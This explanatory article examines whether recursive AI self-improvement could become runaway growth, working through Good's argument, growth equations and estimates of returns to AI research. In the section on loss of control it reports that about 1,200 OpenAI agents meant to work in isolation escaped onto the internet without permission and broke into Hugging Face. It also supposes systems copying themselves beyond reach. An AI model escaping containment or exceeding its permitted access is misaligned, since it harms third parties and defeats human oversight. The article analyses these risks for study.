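# How to recognise runaway self-improvement in AI systems

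## What is meant by runaway self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers take seriously the prospect of an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Others expect fast progress that does not feed on itself strongly enough to cause an explosion. "Runaway" usually refers to the explosive case, but it can mean either that growth feeds on itself or that people can no longer stop it.

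### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. The core of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) takes up only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
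3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

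The first three steps are close to true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the step to the explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains that a machine that designs better than its human designers can design something better than itself. For this to lead to an explosion, the argument also needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, a 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine would be better than the one before, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible, but *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible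 and that Chalmers' defence of them does not succeed.

Good left other premises unstated, including that intelligence is one quantity that an observer can compare across people and machines. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need this premise. It is enough that some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself, and that the abilities people care about increase with it. Whether a system that gets better at programming also gets better at, say, biology is then an open question, not a matter of definition.

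Good's definition compares the machine with any single human, however clever, but the people who build AI systems work in large organisations with a great deal of equipment. A machine could outdo every individual engineer at a company and still design worse systems than the company does. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, but that takes computing power, which the argument leaves out.

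Somebody also has to use the ability to build better machines, and have the means to do so. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, which requires outside resources. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention is the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

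Finally, the premises don't specify how fast the improvement would happen. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors speed up the designers of the next processors, and points out that either could happen without the other. His own version of the argument claims only that each stage follows the last within decades. That would be an enormous event, but it would not compress years of progress into months.

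### Four senses of "self-improvement"

People attach the same term to claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. AI assists researchers. People do the research and use AI systems to write code, find errors or suggest ideas.
2. AI leads research under supervision. AI systems carry out whole pieces of work while people set the direction and check the results.
3. AI builds its successor without people. This requires full automation, the state in which AI systems can do every task in AI research.
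4. Improvement accelerates with no added labour or compute (computing power). The company hires nobody and buys no chips, and each improvement still speeds up the next.

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, placed the field near the weak end of this list, at "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* The field has advanced since then. Chan and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about full automation, in which a system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over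 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for that fully autonomous case. In the same article, Axios uses it for any way AI helps speed up AI research. A headline saying that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true by Axios's definition but false by Anthropic's.

Even if a company had no human researchers left, that would not show that improvement was accelerating. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, a fully automated laboratory could progress at a steady pace or slow down. The technologist Ramez Naam makes this his central argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but questions whether even full autonomy would produce a runaway. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain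 itself. Growth could also accelerate with people still in the loop, as long as their number stayed the same, but the work they still did would set a minimum time for each round of improvement.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that together turn input text into output text. The first big step in making one is pretraining. Software has the network predict each next piece of an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights a little to improve the prediction. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more.

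Reinforcement learning comes next. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) describes the version behind many recent gains in mathematics and coding, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely.

Before and between large training runs, researchers run smaller experiments with changes to the data, algorithms or code, and carry over what seems to work. Researchers have not settled how well these experiments predict the results of very large runs, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Training, experiments and running finished models all use the company's chips, and the finished models include the AI systems that do research. A software improvement can be used in further research almost at once, while new hardware usually requires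 years of manufacturing and construction.

AI systems now write training code, generate artificial training data, and propose and run experiments. A model that writes code for its successor is helping to produce another model, not changing its own weights. People also set the goals and decide which changes count as progress, and the work runs on chips made by others. Older writing on the subject described a simpler process. Muehlhauser (2012) wrote that an intelligence explosion required only that "a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". Today, the thing that improves is usually a company's whole process of people, models and chips. A better model is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a self-improvement loop, since the company may also have hired more researchers or bought more chips.

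Training can look like runaway self-improvement even when it doesn't make a system better at building AI. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times. This made it much better at Go but no better at designing Go programs. Reinforcement learning on code is more relevant, because a model that programs better can help build the next one.

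### Whose "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. His answer depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. Something has to generate the signal that marks a change as an improvement, and something has to be able to revise that signal when it is misleading. He argues that, at present, a model cannot do this equally well at every level of its own design. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which feeds the sound back until it becomes noise. Adding copies of one model does not add the variety that the loop needs, because the copies share the same training.

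He cites as evidence an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not make good use of feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. The experiment covers two case studies, so it is weak evidence on its own.

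The microphone comparison also fits AI research imperfectly, because experiments give the model information from outside itself. Their results do not depend on what the model expected, and Chan and colleagues stress that AI agents can quickly test a change and see whether it helped. Salvaggio's worry seems strongest for the choice of what to investigate, and weaker for work towards a measurable target that people have already picked.

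*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a *Science* article by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2026), objects more broadly to the picture of a single self. It argues that any explosion will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears". The three authors, who all belong to a Google research team, expect intelligence to grow "like a city". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of cooperation such as language, writing and bureaucracy, not from better individual brains. They find something similar inside reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce what amounts to an argument among several perspectives, and amplifying this made them more accurate on hard problems. Agents can now also split into copies, divide a task between them and recombine the results.

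Evans and colleagues' account of machine intelligence as social is a good corrective to the picture of a lone program that rewrites itself, but it doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate. Chan and colleagues' scenario already involves many systems. They estimate that expert-level AI systems running on one leading developer's present compute could amount to millions of top human researchers. Progress by such a group could accelerate or stall. When Evans and colleagues write that the explosion "is already here", they mean that social forms of machine intelligence exist, and they don't measure whether years of progress are shrinking to months. The presence of many systems also doesn't settle who is in control. Evans and colleagues themselves observe that a corporation or a state acts in ways that no individual member can fully control.

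### Two meanings of "runaway"

Runaway growth means that each improvement speeds up the next, with no increase in human labour or computing power from outside the loop. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or redirect a system in practice. Writers have long conflated the two. Good separated them with his proviso about docility, which Chalmers omits when he quotes the passage. The novelist Vernor Vinge had earlier quoted it with the proviso intact in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that brought the word "singularity" into wide use. But Vinge credits Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway" and moves straight on to machines that would not be humanity's tools. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) combines both ideas in one phrase about change "faster than humanity can understand or control".

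Runaway improvement and loss of human control can each occur without the other. If a company's AI systems did all its research on a fixed stock of chips, and each advance came sooner than the last, the improvement would be runaway. It would still be under human control if staff could halt the work whenever they chose, and sometimes did. By contrast, a system of fixed ability could copy itself onto computers its makers cannot reach, so that nobody could stop it. Ordinary computer worms already behave this way.

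The two claims also need different evidence. Assessing runaway growth requires measuring the pace of improvement over several rounds, excluding the effect of extra staff and chips. Assessing loss of control requires observing what happens when people try to stop or redirect the system. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skills coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This is serious evidence about containment, but it doesn't show whether the next model will arrive sooner than the last one did. Nor does a steep rise in test scores show whether the company could stop the system, and a working off switch doesn't show that improvements have stopped speeding up further improvement.

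Runaway growth makes loss of control more likely, which probably explains why people confuse the two meanings. Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as a separate risk that automating AI research could make worse, because people who do less of the research lose both the chances and the expertise to catch faults. Faster progress also leaves less time to respond. Even if growth does run away, loss of control still has to be shown with separate evidence.

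### Capability indexes and time horizons

Claims about growth in AI capability need a way to measure it. A capability index gives each model one score computed from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark no longer separates the best models once they solve nearly all of its tasks. An index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, from the whole table of results, so it can compare models that have no test in common. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Anthropic computes its own version (AECI). The units of an index are a convention. Chalmers noted that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it does not. An upward bend in an index therefore shows faster growth only on that index's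 scale, and treating it as evidence of runaway self-improvement requires an argument that the scale is the right one.

A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50 percent, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve of the model's success against the human times. Scientific American gives a time horizon of about two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. That figure is the time a skilled person would need, although the magazine describes it as how long a model can sustain a complex task before it fails. The model may have taken far less time or more, and at a 50 percent success rate it would fail about half the tasks of that length.

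## When does a feedback loop turn into runaway growth?

Feedback loops are common in technology, but most do not run away. Engineers use computers with the latest chips to design the next ones, yet the chip industry has needed more and more research effort to keep up its pace. AI research would behave differently only if each improvement helped the search for the next one by more than the search got harder. Philosophers first stated this condition in words, and economists later wrote it as an equation. In both versions, growth accelerates when its percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

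### Two early conditions

Chalmers' proportionality thesis, that smarter systems are proportionately better at designing their successors, could fail for reasons other than diminishing returns. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Chalmers also points out that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over enough generations to reach superintelligence, which he suggests might mean 100 times human intelligence.

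At 10 percent per generation, getting from human level to 100 times human level would take 49 generations. The thesis doesn't include the length of a generation, but if each one took a year, intelligence would grow by 10 percent a year for about half a century. That growth would be exponential but not runaway, because the percentage rate would never rise.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included time in his condition for runaway growth. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the rate of change in intelligence as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to make the system smarter.

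If the system does all the work of improving itself, the effort is proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but by only a fixed amount each year if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth accelerates if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, or if effort rises faster than intelligence. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* objects that the main reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as spare hardware that better software could use, provide only one-off gains. If so, the case for a fast explosion would depend on a huge rise in effort.

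In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his warning that the equations are "intended for illustration only". He expected the assumption of constant recalcitrance to fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. The equation is also hard to test because neither intelligence nor recalcitrance has a unit of measurement.

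### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation use an equation with the same structure, but with terms that researchers can at least try to estimate. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

- $A$ is the quality of AI software. It covers both efficiency (the same work with less compute) and capability (work that earlier systems could not do).
- $dA/dt$ is the speed at which $A$ increases.
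- $E$ is effective research labour, roughly the number of researchers that all the human and AI labour amounts to.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how progress responds to more labour. At $\lambda = 1$, twice the labour gives twice the progress. Below 1, it gives less than twice, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 1$, a workforce of fixed size adds the same amount to $A$ every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage as $A$ rises.

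The equation leaves out limits on compute and data. It also does not specify how to weigh efficiency against capability in $A$, which Chan and colleagues call a frustrating gap.

Under full automation, AI systems do all the research, and Chan and colleagues assume that the amount of research labour, $E$, is proportional to the quality of the software, $A$, so that $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. This is easy to justify if the improvements let finished models run on less compute, since halving the compute a model needs lets the same chips run twice as many copies. It is harder to justify if the improvements make the systems smarter rather than more numerous, because Chan and colleagues then have to assume that a given gain in capability is worth a proportionate number of extra researchers, which they admit is questionable. The assumption could also understate the gain, since even a very large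 number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Putting $kA$ in place of $E$ gives $dA/dt = k^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ if the exponent $\lambda-\beta$ is positive, meaning $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as $r = \lambda/\beta$, so growth accelerates when $r$ is above 1.

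When research labour grows steadily, $r$ is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of labour. Under full automation, the better software then supplies new labour. If $r$ is 1.4, ten doublings of labour yield 14 doublings of software quality, which supply 14 doublings of labour for the next stretch. If $r$ is 0.8, ten doublings yield only eight. If $r$ is exactly 1, ten doublings yield ten, and growth is a steady exponential, like Chalmers' 10 percent per generation with generations of equal length.

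### Three worked examples

Chan and colleagues use $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which are averages of very uncertain historical estimates for three fields of AI research. These values give an $r$ of about 1.39 and a $\lambda-\beta$ of 0.39. Each doubling of $A$ then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

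In Chan and colleagues' example, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level. $A$ has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. They round this up to nine doublings, which take 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + ... months, or about 17 months in total. By then the software is 512 times as good as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

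If $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, then $r$ is 0.8 and the exponent is −0.2. Each doubling takes $2^{0.2}$ times as long as the last, or about 15 percent longer. The same nine doublings now take more than six years, and by the end the growth rate has fallen to less than a third of its initial value. AI systems still do all the research, each one still builds a better successor, and the software still improves without limit, but the growth isn't runaway because its rate keeps falling.

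| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r ≈ 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Third doubling | 5.9 months | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |
| Ninth doubling | 13.6 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine doublings | 75 months | 40.5 months | 17 months |

The 17 months should not be taken as a forecast, partly because it depends on more than $r$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference $\lambda-\beta$ determines how quickly. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both half as large, $r$ would still be about 1.39, but reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the workforce multiplies progress by about 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that slow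 research.

The example may also be too cautious because it starts from today's pace, with no jump when AI systems take over the research. The automated workforce that Chan and colleagues expect would be far larger than the thousands of researchers at today's companies.

### Why generation time matters

If every doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is 4.5 months divided by (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. On a graph, the curve would climb ever more steeply towards a vertical line at about month 19, called a vertical asymptote, without crossing it. Mathematicians call that point in time a singularity.

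No real process could follow this curve to the end. The 20th doubling would take about 19 hours and the 30th a little over an hour, far less time than a single large training run takes. Chan and colleagues accept that the equation breaks down at this point, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. They also expect $r$ to drop below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits. Economists have so far checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than several doublings a month.

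The equation also assumes that each tiny improvement speeds up research instantly, which is wrong even before growth reaches any physical limit. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what happens when improvement comes in rounds like this. He calls the length of each round the generation time.

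Capability cannot become infinite in a finite time if it improves in rounds that each take some minimum time and add a finite amount, however large. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and its rate of increase equals its own square. If improvement is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round instead adds the square of the current value, capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but if a round takes six months, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date.

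A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite, a requirement Ord calls the Zeno condition. If rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by the number of the round), the generation time also approaches zero, but too slowly. Ten rounds take 35 months, 100 take 62 and 1,000 take 90, and the total grows without limit.

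The gains have to meet a much weaker requirement, which is that their total has no finite ceiling. Even a fixed gain in each round produces a vertical asymptote if the Zeno condition holds, but without that condition no gains are large enough to produce one. So growth this extreme depends mostly on shortening the rounds rather than getting more out of each one.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with this property in 1985. In his model, AI systems design faster chips and then run on them, so each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many would happen within four years. Ord finds the model instructive but impractical, because each new generation of chips has taken more labour and money than the last, and there is a limit to how quickly factories can produce them.

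### Faster than exponential, but without a vertical line

Ord shows that growth faster than exponential doesn't always head for a vertical asymptote, though economists' models had made it natural to assume that it does. Such growth always does in the equation Chan and colleagues use, in which the speed of improvement is proportional to a power of $A$. But if the speed is proportional to $A\log A$, growth is doubly exponential, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. $A$ then eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date.

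He suggests one way this could happen. If $A$ is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the group grows because they learn from each other, total progress might follow $A\log A$. This kind of growth is a narrow special case in continuous models, but when improvement comes in rounds whose length cannot fall to zero, it happens whenever the gains grow faster than capability.

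Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, with the monthly rate continuing to rise by 10 percentage points. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting value. This growth would be accelerating, and with no added labour or compute it would be runaway growth, but it would have no vertical asymptote. Falling doubling times therefore do not indicate a coming singularity. Doubling time depends on both the length of a round and the size of its gain, but only the length of the round determines whether growth has a vertical asymptote.

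Ord uses $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$ instead of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the values of $r$ usually differ. He also warns that returns above 1 over a limited period are evidence for an explosion but don't prove one, because the eventual outcome depends on how returns change at levels nobody has reached yet.

The length of a generation depends on what is being improved. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord thinks the fast loops cover too little of AI research to continue on their own, because a system that improves its scaffold but never the model inside it will soon run out of improvements. He considers it very unlikely that generation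 times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

If he is right, an explosion would probably go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate while AI systems shorten the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster but steady exponential and eventually level off. Runaway growth in the strict sense would then be temporary. That isn't very reassuring, because a steady pace ten times that of human researchers would still bring a decade of progress every year.

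### Growth before full automation

The equation with $E = kA$ applies only when AI systems do all the research. People still do much of it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this mixed case. It examines when AI progress reaches "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This means the same as runaway growth. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter definition than that of Chan and colleagues.

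The model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 percent change in an input. It tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Algorithmic efficiency affects the speed of further improvement in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which help with the research. Growth accelerates when these two effects together mean that a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by more than 1 percent.

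Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software adds $s$ percent to effective research labour. Under the assumptions of Chan and colleagues, full automation is the special case where $s$ equals 1. More generally, $E$ is proportional to $A^s$, and by the same steps as before, growth accelerates when $r \times s$ is above 1. With $r$ at 1.39, $s$ must be above 0.72, so runaway growth could begin before AI systems do all the work.

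But $s$ is not the share of tasks that AI systems perform. They could write nearly all of a company's code and $s$ could still be low if, for example, every project had to wait for a person to decide what to try next. A better model would then add little to the total research effort.

The elasticities can also change over time, so acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could lead to what they call growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems improve only one of them. Even if they reduced the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and the spurt would end. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. One that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

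Acceleration might also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. The loop can continue as long as AI systems get better at finding algorithmic improvements, even if they don't get better at medicine, management or most other paid work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, probably in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as software and mathematics. This would count as runaway growth in AI research, even if it barely affected the rest of the economy for a while.

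They also describe a wider loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which is used to buy more chips and data. This loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. But it is slower, and they leave it out when they put numbers into the model. Growth through this loop is also different from runaway growth on a fixed stock of compute.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

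For their rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a product of three factors. Growth accelerates if the product is above 1.

1. The return to research is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. It plays the role of $r$, except that effort here includes compute as well as labour.
2. The second factor is how much extra research effort comes from a gain in AI capability.
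3. The third is how much capability comes from a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The last two, multiplied together, are the $s$ of the simpler version.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the compute for experiments have each grown roughly threefold a year. For the third factor they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training compute does, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly triple research effort, which requires about 15 percent more effort for each point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

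There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort a point is worth, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the recent past. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey published in 2026 with the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. If 16 points brought a fourfold gain, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. To meet the 15 percent threshold, the same 16 points would have needed to raise it about ninefold.

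Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. The gap they find is much smaller than Naam's five- to tenfold estimate. But the true gap may be wider than 9 against 15, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineers' labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in it raises research effort by less than fourfold.

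However, the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, while the condition depends on the value of the newest point. Suppose the entire fourfold gain in productivity came from the last eight of the 16 points. Each of those eight would then be worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each would be worth 9 percent, which is below it. The average doesn't show which case holds, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising.

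The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Using that figure instead of threefold would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent a point, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than algorithmic efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15 percent.

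Because these inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is only weak evidence that the loop falls short of runaway growth. Stronger evidence would require better data from inside the companies. The most useful missing number is probably the second factor, the research effort that each gain in capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment to measure how much productivity rises with capability. For example, a company could give some research teams a new model while similar teams kept the old one, and compare their progress.

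## What could keep the loop from sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that today's loop is somewhat weaker than it needs to be to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues list several obstacles that could keep it there: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time.

An obstacle can slow research without preventing runaway growth. If something made all research half as fast, every doubling of software quality would take twice as long, but $r$ would stay the same, so growth that would have accelerated would still accelerate. Obstacles that get worse as AI improves matter most, because they can push $r$ below 1.

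### Diminishing returns

Researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more labour to maintain the same rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, tried to measure how strongly this applies to AI by estimating $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues averaged these estimates for their 17-month example.

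Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field each year. To measure the results, they used existing estimates of how quickly better software had reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance. They then compared how often each had doubled.

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but they are very uncertain. For language models, the 90 percent credible interval (the range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, given the statistical model) is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so they include both accelerating and fading growth.

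Both measures are also weak. A count of language papers misses relevant work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired the "residual connections" used in language models. For results, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Some of the errors could make $r$ too low. For example, research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a measure that included both might show higher returns than one based on companies alone.

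Estimates of $r$ could be too high because they come from a period when training compute grew very quickly, and some software improvements only pay off at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. Crediting the whole gain to research overstates what the same research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. This is a serious problem because runaway growth, by definition, has to happen without added compute.

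Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of effort that includes compute, using OpenAI figures from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute a two-thirds weight, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending, and estimated $r$ at about 0.96.

Even that figure assumes that compute and labour grow together. If AI systems add labour while compute stays fixed, only a third of the research input grows, so doubling the labour raises research effort by 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill conclude that every estimate of $r$ should then be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and only the very top of the interval for language models still exceeds 1.

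Other economists are pessimistic based on spending data. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and they estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But this doesn't by itself put $r$ below 1. Ideas also get harder to find in Chan and colleagues' worked example, where growth still accelerates because the extra labour more than makes up for it.

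Large AI workforces could be another source of diminishing returns. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and compute to a problem increases loss and repetition, and predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. In the growth equation, repetition means a low $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ also fell as the workforce grew, a loop could start with $r$ above 1 and weaken as it expanded.

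### Compute for experiments

Dividing $r$ by three is right only if labour can replace compute to a particular, limited degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well it can. More or better researchers might need fewer experiments, because they could choose and design them more carefully. But if ideas eventually have to be tested in large experiments, extra researchers will end up waiting for chips.

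Whitfill and Wu describe research effort, $F$, with a standard formula from economics:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is labour and $\gamma$ (gamma) sets the weight of compute. The key parameter, the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits output. At exactly 1 the formula takes a simpler form, which Ho and Whitfill used when they divided by three.

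Suppose the inputs have equal weight, compute stays fixed and labour grows 1,000-fold. If $\sigma$ is 2, research effort grows about 266-fold. If $\sigma$ is 1, it grows about 32-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and it never will, however much labour grows.

If $\sigma$ is above 1, growth can accelerate under the usual condition that $r$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute caps research effort. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

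The estimate of $\sigma$ is based on how companies responded to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for researchers will buy much more compute per employee. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate is 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

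Another version of the model assumes that research needs a given number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than a given amount of compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is then −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so doubling the labour alone would add nothing.

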